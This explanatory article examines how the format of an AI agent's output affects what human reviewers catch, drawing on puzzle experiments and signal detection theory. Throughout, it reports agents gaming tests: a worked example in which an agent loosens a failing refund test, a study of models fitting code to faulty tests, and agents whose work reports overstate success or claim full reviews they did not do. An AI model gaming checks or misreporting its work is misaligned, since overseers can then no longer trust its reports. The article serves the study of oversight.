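# How the format of AI output affects what human reviewers can detect

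## What a reviewer of AI work is shown

An AI agent is a system that carries out a task through many actions of its own, such as editing files, running commands or browsing websites. The reviewer, or overseer, is the person who decides whether the agent's work is acceptable. Reviewers rarely watch the work happen and instead see it in a format such as a summary, a list of changed lines or a chart. Researchers study which faults people find in which format, drawing on cognitive psychology and on studies of people who use agents in their jobs.

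### One run in five formats

Suppose a shop's payment program adds a 10% fee to every order. A customer buys three items at $1.17 each. The program rounds the fee on each item from $0.117 to $0.12, for a total of $0.36. The correct fee on the $3.51 order is $0.35. The shop asks a coding agent to fix the rounding error, and the agent edits four files. In three of them, it makes the program round once, on the total. It doesn't change the refund code, which still rounds item by item, so a test that expects a refunded fee of exactly $0.35 fails. In the fourth file, the agent loosens that test to accept any answer within a cent. It then reruns the tests and correctly reports that they all pass, but the shop now charges a fee of $0.35 on this order and refunds $0.36.

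The *log* is the record of actions that the software around the agent makes automatically; the agent does not write it. This run has 59 entries, the median that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, found across thousands of real coding sessions. Four entries matter:

```
31  run tests   46 passed, 1 failed (test_refunds.py)
32  read file   test_refunds.py
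33  edit file   test_refunds.py
34  run tests   47 passed
```

Anyone who opens entry 33 will find the loosened test. The order of events also suggests a problem, because the agent edited the test between a failure and a pass and never changed the refund code.

The *self-report* is the agent's closing summary: "I fixed the rounding error in the fee calculation. The program now rounds once, on the order total. All tests pass." It leaves out the loosened test. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found a cruder fault, a report of passing tests in a session whose log contains no test run. A reviewer could expose that fault by running the tests, but in the fee example the tests would pass, so running them would not reveal the omission.

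A *diff* is a display of the lines added to and removed from a set of files. With fees in cents, the part that matters looks like this:

```
test_refunds.py
- assert refund_fee(order) == 35
+ assert abs(refund_fee(order) - 35) <= 1
```

The change is visible in the last of the diff's four files. A reader who knows the code can see that the new test is weaker than the old one, but the diff does not show that the old test had just failed.

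A *reasoning trace*, also called a chain of thought, is the text a model writes while working towards an answer. In this run it includes the lines "The refund test gets 36 and expects 35. That is only a cent of rounding. I'll allow a difference of 1 and rerun." No other format gives both the edit and the reason for it. But a model may not write such a thought down, or the reviewer may not receive it. Only 670 of the 5,851 sessions that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich studied contained any separate reasoning text, and its median length was 40 characters.

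A flowchart of the run might have five boxes: read fee code, find rounding error, change rounding, update tests, run tests (pass). The AI loosened a test during "update tests", but the box would look the same if it had added a stricter one, so the reviewer cannot tell from the flowchart which it did.

### Who reviews, and how much they read

Researchers know most about software developers, who often check the work of an agent they started themselves. Users of the coding agent Claude Code spend an average of 20 hours a week with it, according to its developer, Anthropic, so they have plenty to check. Agents' changes commonly reach a project as pull requests, which are proposed changes that someone can review before they join the main code. In *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) found that the developer who had invoked the agent was the only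 person to examine the change in 40.1% of agent-written pull requests. The comparable figure for human-written pull requests was 21.5%.

Many AI-written code changes have had no human reviewer. Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, found no recorded review for 61% of 33,596 agent-written pull requests in popular projects on the code-hosting site GitHub. AI reviewers alone handled 59% of the rest, so only about 16% of the total had any human comment. But in projects where both people and agents submit changes, 29% of the agents' pull requests went without review, compared with 35% of the people's. Human review of agents' work may also be becoming more common. Agarwal and colleagues report that the share of merged agent pull requests with no human review fell from over half in mid-2025 towards the rate of about 14% for human-written ones by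 early 2026. They warn that such comparisons can reverse, depending on whether the developer who invoked the agent counts as an independent reviewer. In a survey of over 1,100 developers by Sonar, which sells code-checking software, 48% said they always verify AI-written code before committing it.

Evaluators at AI companies and government institutes also review agents, to learn what a model can do and how it behaves. The obvious obstacle for them is the length of the transcripts. *Transect* (Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues, 2026), a paper led from the UK AI Security Institute, describes transcripts that run to hundreds of pages. In one run, an agent researched and wrote a machine-learning paper with the help of 79 sub-agents, and together they produced about 13 million tokens (words or fragments of words), which would take roughly 650 hours to read at 250 words a minute. Evaluators therefore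 read only a sample. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026) suggests reading some transcripts in full and only the start and end of others, to cover more of them, but someone who read the payment run that second way would miss entry 33.

Developers tend to skip the log even when it is short. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) reports interviews with 17 experienced developers, 12 of them at one company, in July and August 2025. They rarely watched an agent's log or reasoning while it worked. Afterwards they looked through diffs, skimmed summaries of the changes and often took passing tests as proof that the code was right. One explained that test results are easier to review than code, while another read and approved every line. Relying on tests is sensible as long as the tests are good, but it fails in the payment run.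 The developers had mostly given their agents small tasks, which may be why they saw little need to watch.

Reviewers also become less attentive over time. In *I'm Not Reading All of That*, Catalan, Monderin and colleagues (2026) observed four engineers working with a coding agent and saw their engagement drop as its output accumulated. Afterwards, none could say how many functions the finished script had. The sample is very small, but data from a much larger group fit the pattern. Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). An earlier Anthropic post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, uses the term "approval fatigue" for the loss of attention that comes from approving so many requests. Most of the requests probably concern harmless commands, so a high approval rate does not prove carelessness. But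 users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, which suggests that they do push back when asked in a different form.

### Honest error and misaligned behaviour

The agent in the payment case may have loosened the test because it took a cent of tolerance to be normal in tests that involve money. That would be an honest error, because the agent tried to do what the shop asked and got it wrong. Or training may have rewarded the agent for getting tests to pass, and loosening this one was the quickest way. That would be misaligned behaviour, in which a system pursues something other than what the user asked for. This kind is usually called reward hacking, which *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents* (2026) defines as passing evaluation checks without completing the intended task. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) lists changes to tests, assertions or expected outputs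 as one form of it. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026), an analysis of 20,574 coding sessions, uses "misalignment" more loosely, for any departure from a developer's instruction or visible intention, including honest misunderstandings.

Current models sometimes game their tests. In *Truthgate*, Ghosh (2026) found that Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed 39 of 180 tasks that no honest solution could pass, each time by fitting its code to the faulty test. The model disclosed this when asked for a report, but not otherwise.

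Most experiments on human reviewers do not show them misaligned behaviour, so the results apply to it only by inference. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) had people check a web-browsing agent that made its own honest mistakes. In a test of permission requests, Anthropic swapped a dangerous command into the text that people saw. The inference is safest for formats that the agent does not write, such as diffs, which show a loosened test the same way whatever led to it. It is weaker for summaries, because an agent rewarded in training for winning approval may learn to leave out whatever loses it. Catch rates measured on honest summaries therefore probably overestimate how often reviewers would catch misaligned behaviour. Planted faults can also lead to overestimates if they are more blatant than the faults that agents really produce.

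### Absent or unnoticed

A reviewer can miss a fault because the format leaves out the evidence of it, or because the reviewer overlooks evidence that is there. The payment agent's self-report doesn't mention the loosened test, and the flowchart is too coarse to show it. The log, the diff and the reasoning trace all show it, but a reviewer could overlook it among the many details that are in order.

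Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues observed both failures. In their first study, twelve participants used the agent to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium. In six runs, the agent could not find the price for a child and used an estimate. Three of those six participants noticed. In a second study, the researchers tested three shorter displays: a flowchart, a summary with citations, and a checklist of requirements and assumptions. One participant pointed out that only the checklist showed what the agent had been unable to find.

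The two failures need different remedies. A reviewer who overlooked the loosened test in the diff may catch it with more time or a highlight on the right line. A reviewer who has only the self-report needs another format, because the self-report doesn't reveal the change. One can tell which failure has occurred by showing the same material to someone who already knows about the fault and asking them to point to it.

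### Measuring what reviewers detect

The *catch rate* is the share of faulty items that a reviewer flags, and the *false alarm rate* is the share of sound items they flag. Suppose three people each review 200 runs, 100 faulty and 100 sound, so the counts below are also percentages.

| Reviewer | Faulty runs flagged (of 100) | Sound runs flagged (of 100) | d' |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 80 | 20 | 1.68 |
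| Suspicious | 95 | 50 | 1.64 |
| Rejects everything | 100 | 100 | 0 |

The person who rejects everything has a perfect catch rate and would have done just as well with the screen switched off. What that person lacks is *sensitivity*, the ability to tell faulty from sound items, apart from any general leaning to accept or reject. Signal detection theory, the part of psychology that deals with such judgements, measures sensitivity as

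d' = z(catch rate) − z(false alarm rate)

where z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve: the number of standard deviations from the mean below which that proportion of the curve lies. Thus z(50%) is 0, z(80%) is 0.84 and z(20%) is −0.84, and the careful reviewer scores 0.84 − (−0.84) = 1.68.

The formula assumes that every run gives the reviewer some impression of how wrong it looks. Impressions of faulty runs have a higher average than impressions of sound runs but the same spread, and the reviewer flags whatever lies above a threshold. The distance between the two averages, in standard deviations, is d'. Lowering the threshold raises the rates of both catches and false alarms but doesn't change d'. That is roughly the difference between the first two reviewers. The suspicious one catches 15 more faulty runs but raises 30 more false alarms, and is no better at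 telling faulty runs from sound ones. For the person who rejects everything, both rates are 100% and z(100%) is infinite, so analysts commonly enter 99.5% for both, and the two terms cancel to give a d' of zero.

A change of format can shift a reviewer's threshold for flagging work without improving their ability to tell faulty work from sound work. A red banner above every diff might well raise the catch rate simply because people would flag more of everything, so the false alarm rate is needed to tell this apart from better detection. How common faults are affects how many of a reviewer's flags turn out to be mistaken in daily use, but it doesn't affect either rate.

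In a test of permission requests, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers and, once in each session, replaced a request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 143 times, a catch rate of 13.6%. An automatic check, which Anthropic was about to make the default, blocked 89% of the same commands. The announcement gives no false alarm rate for either, so we can't tell how well they distinguished dangerous commands from safe ones. If the testers refused safe commands as often as users refuse requests in ordinary work, about 3% of the time, their d' would be 0.78. If they also refused 13.6% of safe commands, it would be zero, and their refusals would have been unrelated to the danger. The catch rate also fell during a session, from about 17% early on to about 5% after 50 or more requests. Without false alarm rates, we can't tell whether the testers had stopped seeing the danger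 or had become more willing to approve requests.

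## Why the same problem can be easy in one form and hard in another

The clearest evidence that presentation affects difficulty comes from puzzles. A puzzle has exact rules, so a psychologist can rewrite it with different objects and prove that the structure is the same. Two problems are *isomorphic* if their states and permitted moves match one for one, so any solution to one translates into a solution to the other.

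### Disks, monsters and globes

The Tower of Hanoi has three pegs and, in its usual laboratory version, three disks of different sizes. The solver must turn one arrangement into another by moving one disk at a time. Only the top disk of a pile can move, and no disk may rest on a smaller one. Each disk can be on any of the three pegs, and size fixes the order within a pile, so there are 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 permitted arrangements.

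In the 1970s, the psychologists John Hayes and Herbert Simon disguised this puzzle as stories about three monsters of different sizes holding globes of different sizes. In the "move" problem the monsters pass globes to one another. In the "change" problem each monster keeps its globe but can change the globe's size. The table matches the parts of the puzzle to the parts of each story, using the monster rules from *Processing Constraints and Problem Difficulty* (Kotovsky and Kushmerick, 1991).

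| | Disks and pegs | Monster move | Monster change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three things in a fixed order | Disks, by size | Globes, by size | Monsters, by size |
| Three places for each | Pegs | Monsters | Globe sizes |
| One move | A disk goes to another peg | A globe goes to another monster | A monster's globe changes size |
| Departure rule | Only the smallest disk on a peg may leave | Only the largest globe a monster holds may leave | If several monsters have globes of one size, only the largest monster may change its globe |
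| Arrival rule | No disk may join a smaller disk | No globe may join a larger globe | No monster may change its globe to the size a larger monster has |

The order of sizes is reversed, so the smallest disk corresponds to the largest globe in the move problem and to the largest monster in the change problem. The left, middle and right pegs correspond to the small, medium and large monsters in the move problem, and to the small, medium and large globe sizes in the change problem. Moving the smallest disk from the left peg to the right peg is therefore equivalent to passing the largest globe from the small monster to the large monster, or to changing the large monster's globe from small to large.

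Hayes and Simon reported in 1977 that people took about twice as long to solve change problems as move problems. For the monster versions, people usually worked with pencil and paper and thought aloud. In 1985, Kenneth Kotovsky, Hayes and Simon tested a wider range of versions. The hardest took an average of 29.39 minutes, 16 times as long as the original disk version, which took 1.83 minutes. *Why are Situations Hard?* (Lewis, 1992) gives a time of 14 minutes for the move problem.

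Changing a puzzle's story does not always change how hard it is. When psychologists replaced the missionaries and cannibals in a well-known river-crossing puzzle with elves and men, solving times did not measurably change. Something more specific than a new story must make the monster problems hard.

### Memory load and rule learning

The shortest solution is the same length in every version, and the number of permitted moves at each point is also the same, so neither can explain the gap. Kotovsky, Hayes and Simon studied the effort of checking whether a move is legal. In one experiment, they briefly showed people single moves and asked whether the rules allowed them. People answered more slowly when they had to picture more objects and places. They checked the departure rule of the move problem quickly, since they only had to compare two globes in the hands of one monster. The arrival rule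 took longer, because the two globes are in different places and people must remember one of them. The change problem is harder still, because people have to imagine a globe at its new size and then compare it with a real one.

These delays were much too short to add up to the difference in total time. Kotovsky and Kushmerick argue that the two are linked through planning. People began with a long exploratory phase in which they moved slowly, broke rules and ended up no closer to the goal than when they started. Then, within about a minute, they went almost straight to the solution, at a similar speed in every version. The exploratory phase was longer in the hard versions. Remembering and applying the rules took up so much working memory, the small store for what people are currently thinking about, that they could not plan even two moves ahead. Learning the rules freed enough room to plan.

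Kotovsky and Kushmerick built a computer model of this account, with a memory store that holds about five items. At first, the departure rule takes up three items and the arrival rule four in the move problem, while in the change problem they take up four and five. The store must also hold the objects and places in a move, along with any subgoals. Once the load passes five, items quickly start to drop out. Each time the model breaks a rule, it has some chance of learning that rule as a single item. Until it learns the arrival rule of the change problem, checking that rule fills the store and leaves no room for a plan.

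### Rules in the head and rules in the objects

If a puzzle is hard because people must remember its rules, it should become easier when its objects enforce them. Zhang and Norman (1994) tested this in *Representations in Distributed Cognitive Tasks*. They use the term *representational effect* for the finding that different presentations of the same underlying structure can lead to very different behaviour. They give the example that 73 × 27 is easier to work out than LXXIII × XXVII, although the numbers are the same.

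Zhang and Norman reversed the usual sizes, so that the largest object was the one free to move. They used up to four rules:

- **One at a time:** the solver may move only one object at a time.
- **Arrival:** an object may go only to a plate where it will be the largest.
- **Departure:** only the largest object on a plate may leave it.
- **Pairing:** the smallest and largest objects may share a plate only if the medium one is there too.

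In the first experiment, 24 students played a waitress who had to rearrange three oranges on three plates with one hand. They solved the puzzle with one, two, three and four rules, and had to recite the rules without error before each game. Adding rules lengthens the shortest solution from two moves to eight, so Zhang and Norman divided each result by the minimum number of moves. On that measure, the one-rule puzzle was easiest, followed by the two-rule puzzle. The three-rule puzzle took the longest and led to the most errors, though not significantly more than the four-rule puzzle. The fourth rule, the pairing rule, may not have added to the difficulty because it leaves fewer moves to choose from, which helps people who have no memory to spare for planning.

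In a companion experiment, 24 other students memorised only the one-at-a-time rule, and the objects enforced the other rules. Paper straws that fitted inside one another enforced the departure rule, since a thin straw could not come out until the wider one around it had been removed. Full cups of coffee enforced the departure and arrival rules, since a student could not move a cup while another stood on it, and placing a small cup on a larger one would have spilled the coffee. Specially shaped tea cups enforced both of these rules and the pairing rule. No student made an error in any version. This time the puzzle became harder as the number of rules grew, and students took longest with the tea cups.

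Across the two experiments, the hardest puzzle took up to ten times as long as the easiest. That ratio is not a pure effect of presentation, though, because puzzles with different sets of rules are not isomorphic. The next experiment kept the rules the same. Eighteen students each solved three versions:

| Objects | Rules to memorise | Rules the objects enforced |
|---|---|---|
| Oranges on plates | One at a time, arrival, departure | None |
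| Rings on poles | One at a time, arrival | Departure |
| Cups of coffee | One at a time | Arrival, departure |

Students took the most time, used the most steps and made the most errors with the oranges, followed by the rings and then the cups. They did significantly better with the cups than with the oranges on all three measures, but the rings were significantly better than the oranges only on errors. The difference between the rings and the cups could have been chance. Every error broke a rule that the student had memorised.

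The cups also seem to have helped students find a good strategy, putting the smallest object in its final place first. Students did this in 16 of 18 games with the cups, compared with 11 with the oranges and 10 with the rings. Few could say afterwards which rules the cups had kept them from breaking. They had followed those rules without thinking about them, partly because they already knew that a waitress should not spill coffee.

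In the last experiment, 36 students memorised all the rules, and only the look of the puzzle varied. Nine versions used size, colour or location to show the order of the objects and the place of each. Students were faster and made fewer errors when location showed either the order or the place. Colour was not significantly worse than size for showing the order, although students had to memorise that red came before green and green before yellow. This may be because three colours are too few to strain memory.

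### Tic-tac-toe with numbers

Suppose two players take turns to choose a number from 1 to 9, using each number once, and the first to hold three numbers that add up to 15 wins. This is tic-tac-toe in disguise, as a magic square makes clear:

```
4  9  2
3  5  7
8  1  6
```

Each row, column and diagonal adds up to 15, and no other set of three numbers from the square does. A player who can see the grid can spot a threat at a glance, while someone who has only the numbers must do sums to find it.

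Zhang (1993), in *The Interaction between Perceptual and Cognitive Processes in a Distributed Problem*, had 80 students try to get ten draws in a row within 50 games against a computer that always moved first and never lost. The computer opened in a corner, and a student could draw only by taking the centre, then a side, and then blocking. Students who saw the game as lines succeeded more often, and in fewer games, than students who saw it as numbers. The correct first reply in the number version was 5, but students tended to choose a larger number, perhaps because it seemed a quicker way to reach 15.

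Two other versions of the game replaced the lines with shapes or colours. Each of nine circles contained two, three or four small figures, and a player won by collecting three circles with a figure in common. The circle with four figures stood for the centre, and those with three stood for the corners. Students preferred circles with more figures, so they made the right first move but the wrong second one.

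Zhang then had the computer open in the centre, so that a student had to take two corners to draw the game. The preference for fuller circles now helped. The shape and colour versions were no longer significantly harder than the lines, and only the number version still was. The same displays ranked differently because each drew people towards certain moves, which were right in one game and wrong in the other.

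### The same information for different effort

Larkin and Simon (1987), in *Why a Diagram is (Sometimes) Worth Ten Thousand Words*, distinguish two ways displays can be equivalent. Two displays are *informationally equivalent* if a reader could infer everything in either one from the other. They are *computationally equivalent* if, in addition, whatever is quick and easy to infer from one is also quick and easy to infer from the other. The number game and the grid are informationally equivalent, but a threat is much easier to spot in the grid. A table of coordinates and a graph can contain the same points, but a peak stands out only in the graph.

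Larkin and Simon divide the work of using a display into search (finding the relevant items), recognition (seeing that they fit something the reader knows) and inference (drawing the conclusion). They compared diagrams with text by modelling how a solver would handle physics and geometry problems. In a written description of some pulleys, the facts about one pulley may be several sentences apart, so the solver has to search the whole description. A diagram puts those facts in one place. Diagrams can also help with recognition. If a text describes two parallel lines and a third that crosses them, a drawing shows the eight resulting angles even though the text never mentions them. Inference takes about the same effort either way. These results come from models rather than measurements of people, but they fit the advantage of location in Zhang and Norman's last experiment.

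Whether two displays are computationally equivalent depends on the reader. An experienced chess player sees an open file, a column of empty squares leading towards the opponent, while a beginner sees only separate squares. Similarly, only someone who can read code will see a weakened test in the diff of the payment run.

### How much the set-up matters

Later experiments found that the gap between the disks and the monsters depends on the tools people have. In *Thinking With a Mouse*, Lewis and Spoor (1993) had 20 students solve both puzzles by moving pieces on a screen, while six others used pencil and paper. The screen roughly halved the time on the change problem, from an average of 42 minutes on paper to 23 for the screen users who had to start again if their solution contained an illegal move. But the screen slowed people down on the disks. They made over 40 moves on average, compared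 with 10.5 on paper, when seven would have been enough. Clicking was so easy that they tried moves instead of thinking ahead.

The paper group was very small and probably unusually slow, since a similar group in the 1985 study needed only 14 minutes for the change problem. But the result also raises the question of why the change problem is hard. Lewis and Spoor argue that people expect objects to keep their size, which makes it hard to picture what a move will do. The screen shows them the result. If people only had trouble remembering where things stood, a physical model should have helped too. Kotovsky, Hayes and Simon had tried one, with balloons for globes, and it did little for people without training. But balloons that people inflate and deflate through valves are awkward to use, so the comparison does not settle the question.

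Practice also shrinks the gap. Gunzelmann and Blessing (2000), in *Why Are Some Problems Easy?*, gave people 12 problems in each of three versions, all with the same kind of screen interface. Average times fell below 100 seconds for every version, but the disk version was still the easiest and the monster move version the hardest. People also became faster from one version to the next, although only 2 of the 37 could say accurately what the versions had in common. A test on newcomers may therefore exaggerate how much a format matters to people who use it every day.

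The theory is also better at explaining results than at predicting them. In *External cognition*, Scaife and Rogers (1996) reviewed research on diagrams, animations and virtual reality, and complained that designers had no principled way to predict the value of a new kind of display. They argue that Larkin and Simon leave open how much of the work the diagram does and how much the reader's mind does. Diagrams may also seem easy mainly because people have had so much practice with them. In Zhang's game, even a small change in the opponent's play altered which displays were hard, which supports the complaint. Nobody can deduce from these experiments whether, say, a flowchart of an agent's run will work better than a list of steps.

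### From solving puzzles to spotting faults

A puzzle solver has to find a sequence of moves, and in the hard versions people spent most of their time failing to plan one. A reviewer receives a finished sequence and must decide whether anything in it is wrong. In the puzzle experiment closest to reviewing, people judged whether single moves were legal, and the versions differed by far less than 16 to 1. The large ratios are therefore a poor guide to how much a format could change the share of errors reviewers catch. Studies of people who checked agents' runs as flowcharts or checklists, and experiments on chart reading, are more direct evidence.

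The effort of keeping a rule in mind while searching probably does carry over. To catch the payment agent from its log, a reviewer has to think to check whether the agent edited a test between a failure and a pass, and then connect entries 31, 33 and 34. A display that put those entries side by side would spare the reviewer the search. One that marked every such sequence would also spare the reviewer from having to remember the rule, much as the coffee cups did for the students.

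The other difference is that most review formats are *lossy*, which means nobody could rebuild the full record from them. The monster problems contain everything in the disk puzzle, so a patient person can always solve them. But the payment agent's self-report leaves out the loosened test, so no reviewer could discover it from the report alone.

### Why the full log is best for an ideal reader

In the early 1950s, the statistician David Blackwell worked out when one source of information is at least as useful as another for every possible decision. Let θ be the truth about a run, faulty or sound. Let L be the log, and let S be a summary that a person or program computes from the log alone. "Alone" means that for anyone who already has the log, the summary contains no further evidence about the truth:

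P(S | L, θ) = P(S | L)

The reader chooses an action a, such as accepting or rejecting the work, and receives a payoff u(a, θ) that depends on whether the work was faulty. An ideal reader takes in everything at no cost and always chooses the action with the highest expected payoff. The value of a source X to this reader is

V(X) = E[ max over a of E[ u(a, θ) | X ] ]

The inner part is the payoff the reader expects from an action after seeing X. The reader picks the best action, and the outer E averages over everything X might turn out to contain. Blackwell's result implies that

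V(S) ≤ V(L)

whatever the payoffs are and however common faults may be. The reason is simple. A reader who has the log can compute the summary from it and then do whatever a reader of the summary would have done. The log therefore cannot be worse, and it may be better. Blackwell also proved the harder converse. If one source is at least as good as another for every decision, then someone could process the better source, perhaps adding random noise, to get a source statistically identical to the other.

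The inequality does not apply to a summary that uses information from outside the log. For example, an agent might explain why it loosened a test when the log records only its actions, or a checking program might run extra tests. Such a summary could be more useful than the log, although an ideal reader would still do at least as well with both as with either alone.

Unlike ideal readers, real reviewers need time to find evidence and recognize it. If a reviewer has two minutes and never reaches the entry that contains the evidence, that evidence can't help them. Removing other entries can then help the reviewer reach it, even though doing so also removes information.

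### Shown and noticed

For a reviewer with limited time, the chance of catching a fault has two parts:

P(caught) = P(shown) × P(noticed, given shown)

P(shown) is the share of faulty runs for which the display contains enough evidence to establish the fault. P(noticed, given shown) is the share of those runs in which the reviewer spots the fault. "Caught" means the reviewer can point to the fault, so a lucky guess does not count.

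Take 100 runs in which an agent loosened a test, as in the payment example, and a reviewer who has two minutes for each. A filtered log keeps only test results and edits to test files. It misses one loosened test in ten, because some projects keep tests in files with unexpected names. The figures are invented:

| Format | P(shown) | P(noticed, given shown) | P(caught) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full log | 100% | 30% | 30% |
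| Agent's summary | 20% | 90% | 18% |
| Filtered log | 90% | 70% | 63% |

The summary is the easiest to read, but the reviewer catches the fewest faults with it because in 80 of the 100 runs it shows no sign of a fault. The filtered log hides ten faults completely, yet the reviewer catches more than twice as many with it as with the full log. An ideal reviewer, who noticed every fault shown, would catch 100% with the full log, 90% with the filtered log and 20% with the summary, which agrees with Blackwell's inequality. If extra time let an ordinary reviewer notice more than 63% of the faults in the full log, they would also catch more with it than with the filtered log.

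The filter's advantage also depends on the kind of fault. Suppose that in some other runs the agent deletes a customer's record by mistake. The filtered log shows evidence of this only 10% of the time, so the reviewer catches 10% × 70% = 7% of these faults, while the full log still yields 30%. If a share q of all faulty runs involve a loosened test and the rest involve a deleted record, the catch rate with the filtered log is

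0.63q + 0.07(1 − q)

This exceeds 30% only if q is above about 41%. The filter's designer therefore needs some idea of which faults to expect, just as the best display in Zhang's game depended on how the opponent played.

The formula leaves out false alarms, which may become more common if a reviewer sees almost only test edits and starts flagging harmless ones.

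## Reviewing from the agent's own summary

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich compared coding agents' plans, logged actions and final reports to find out how much of an agent's work its own summary covers. They used 5,851 sessions from SWE-chat, a public collection recorded while developers used agents on their own projects.

### How much of the log a report covers

The researchers used a language model to split each plan into steps and each report into claims. They then sorted every step, action and claim into six types, such as reading a file, editing a file or running a command. If a claim named a file or command, a simple rule matched it to a log entry. A language model judged most of the remaining claims.

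*Omission* is the share of logged actions that no claim refers to:

omission = 1 − (actions matched by a claim) / (all logged actions)

The payment agent made three claims about a run of 59 actions. If each claim matches a different action, the omission rate is 1 − 3/59, or about 0.95, which is also the study's median. The mean was 0.906, so reports mentioned 9.4% of the actions on average.

*Recoverability* is how well someone could rebuild the log from the report alone. The researchers gave a language model only the report, asked it to list the types of action the report implied, and scored the list with a measure called F1:

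F1 = 2 × (actions in common) / (actions listed + actions logged)

Both edits in a list of two also appear in a log of ten. A perfect list would score 1, but the mean score was 0.20 and the median was 0.14.

Both results depend heavily on the length of the report. The median report made four claims, and each claim could match only one action, so "I updated the four fee files" would count as covering a single edit. Four claims could therefore cover at most 4 of the 59 actions in a typical log, or 7%. Even if all four were correct, the F1 would be 8/63, or 0.13, close to the median. The low scores mainly show that the reports are short, as summaries should be, and not whether the missing actions mattered. A report that mentioned only entry 33, the loosened test, would have helped the shop more than one that listed 40 file reads.

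A very incomplete report is also only a weak sign that the developer will later change or remove the agent's code. Omission was only about 1.6 percentage points higher in sessions where this happened than in those where it didn't.

### When the agent departs from its plan

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also asked whether a report resembles the plan more than the work. They measured the overlap between two sequences by their longest common subsequence (LCS), the longest series of steps that appears in both in the same order, even with other steps in between.

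divergence = 1 − LCS(plan, log) / (steps in plan)

repair = LCS(report, plan) / (claims in report) − LCS(report, log) / (claims in report)

Suppose an agent plans to edit a file and run the tests. It reads the file, edits it and reads it again, but reports an edit and a test run. Only one of the two planned steps is in the log, so divergence is 0.5. Both reported steps are in the plan but only one is in the log, so the repair index is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. A positive index means the report is closer to the plan than to the log.

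The median repair index was zero across the 2,327 sessions that had all three records, so reports did not generally favour the plan. But the index rose by 0.77 for each unit of divergence, or 0.73 after correcting for sequence length. Reports were usually closer to the log when agents followed their plans exactly, and usually closer to the plan when agents departed furthest from it. A developer who approved a plan may therefore get back a report that resembles it even though the agent did something else.

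The positive slope is better evidence that reports don't reflect what the agent did than that they follow the plan. Accurate reports would not produce it, because they would match the log however far the agent strayed from the plan. But an agent that ended every session with the same stock phrases about editing and testing would, because a log without edits or tests would match both the plan and the report poorly.

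### Claims that the log does not support

One agent reported passing tests without running any. Its only commands searched the text of test files. Another agent reported creating a pull request, but according to the log, it had only inspected an automated build and read files.

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich could not establish how common such claims are. When they checked 99 of the language model's verdicts by hand, the model had accepted 67% of the claims as supported, while the human coder accepted 36%. Cohen's kappa for their agreement was 0.185, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, so the researchers drew no conclusion from the model's verdicts. They also didn't test human readers, so the recoverability score shows only what a language model, rather than a developer, can infer from a report.

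*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) is a second study of the same collection, in which people compared 435 reports with the records of the work. They found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37% of the reports. They also analysed 339 claims that the agent had admitted were wrong or unsupported after a user challenged them, and 69% of these overstated the agent's success. One agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests, pushed a branch and reported "Done", but it had pushed to a different branch from the one the user needed. This second sample may miss subtler errors, because it includes only problems that users noticed.

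Some reports also hide how much the agent skipped. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, gave 12 models five tasks that required them to review every file in a collection. In 68% of 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file completely unread. The researchers had also planted defects in the files:

| What the agent did | Share of runs | Planted defects missed |
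|---|---|---|
| Read something from every file | 32% | 32% |
| Skipped files and admitted it | 13% | 77% |
| Skipped files and didn't mention it | 19% | 42% |
| Skipped files and claimed a full review | 36% | 58% |

The agents that reported skipping files missed the most defects, but their readers knew the review was incomplete. Smyth and colleagues designed the tasks to require thorough reading, so agents may skip fewer files in everyday work.

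Admissions of failure seem more reliable than claims of success. *AgentSWE* (2026), a test of whether coding agents can build other agents, found nine final reports that conflicted with the records, and all nine claimed completion. None of the 21 reports that admitted failure or partial completion conflicted with the records. The numbers are small, but the pattern is plausible because an agent that gains from looking successful has little reason to invent a failure.

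### Misleading without a false sentence

The payment agent's report misleads by selection, because it describes the order fee accurately but leaves out the loosened test. A report could also mislead by order, if it put the loosened test at the end of a long list of harmless changes. Or it could mislead by tone, if it included the claim that the agent had "made the refund test more robust", which is true in the sense that the test now fails less often.

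When an agent's summary leaves out something important, reviewers have trouble noticing because nothing on the page looks wrong. Doctors face the same difficulty with AI summaries of patients' records. *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* concludes that missing information is the main problem with these summaries and is harder to detect than invented information.

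*How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?* (Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues, 2025) measured changes in tone and emphasis. Four language models summarised 1,000 Amazon reviews and 1,000 news interviews. Another model labelled each original and each summary as positive, neutral or negative, and the two labels differed in 21.86% of cases. Most changes were to or from neutral, and no model switched between positive and negative in more than 4% of its summaries. Some changes are probably labelling errors, since the labelling model agreed with customers' star ratings on only 92% of a test set.

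To measure position effects, the researchers split each original into thirds and used software to compare the meaning of each third with the summary. In 5.94% of cases, the summary was markedly closer to the beginning than to the middle. Instructing one model, Llama 3 8B, to cover every part of the text and keep its sentiment did not help on the Amazon reviews. The share of summaries that leaned towards the beginning rose from 7.0% to 22.9%, and the share with a changed sentiment rose slightly, from 14.5% to 15.2%.

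The four models were small or old even in 2025. *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content*, the version of the study published that December, added two newer models, and the averages rose to 26.42% for changed sentiment and 10.12% for position. Both new models were still far smaller than the ones behind today's leading coding agents, so the rates may not apply to those agents.

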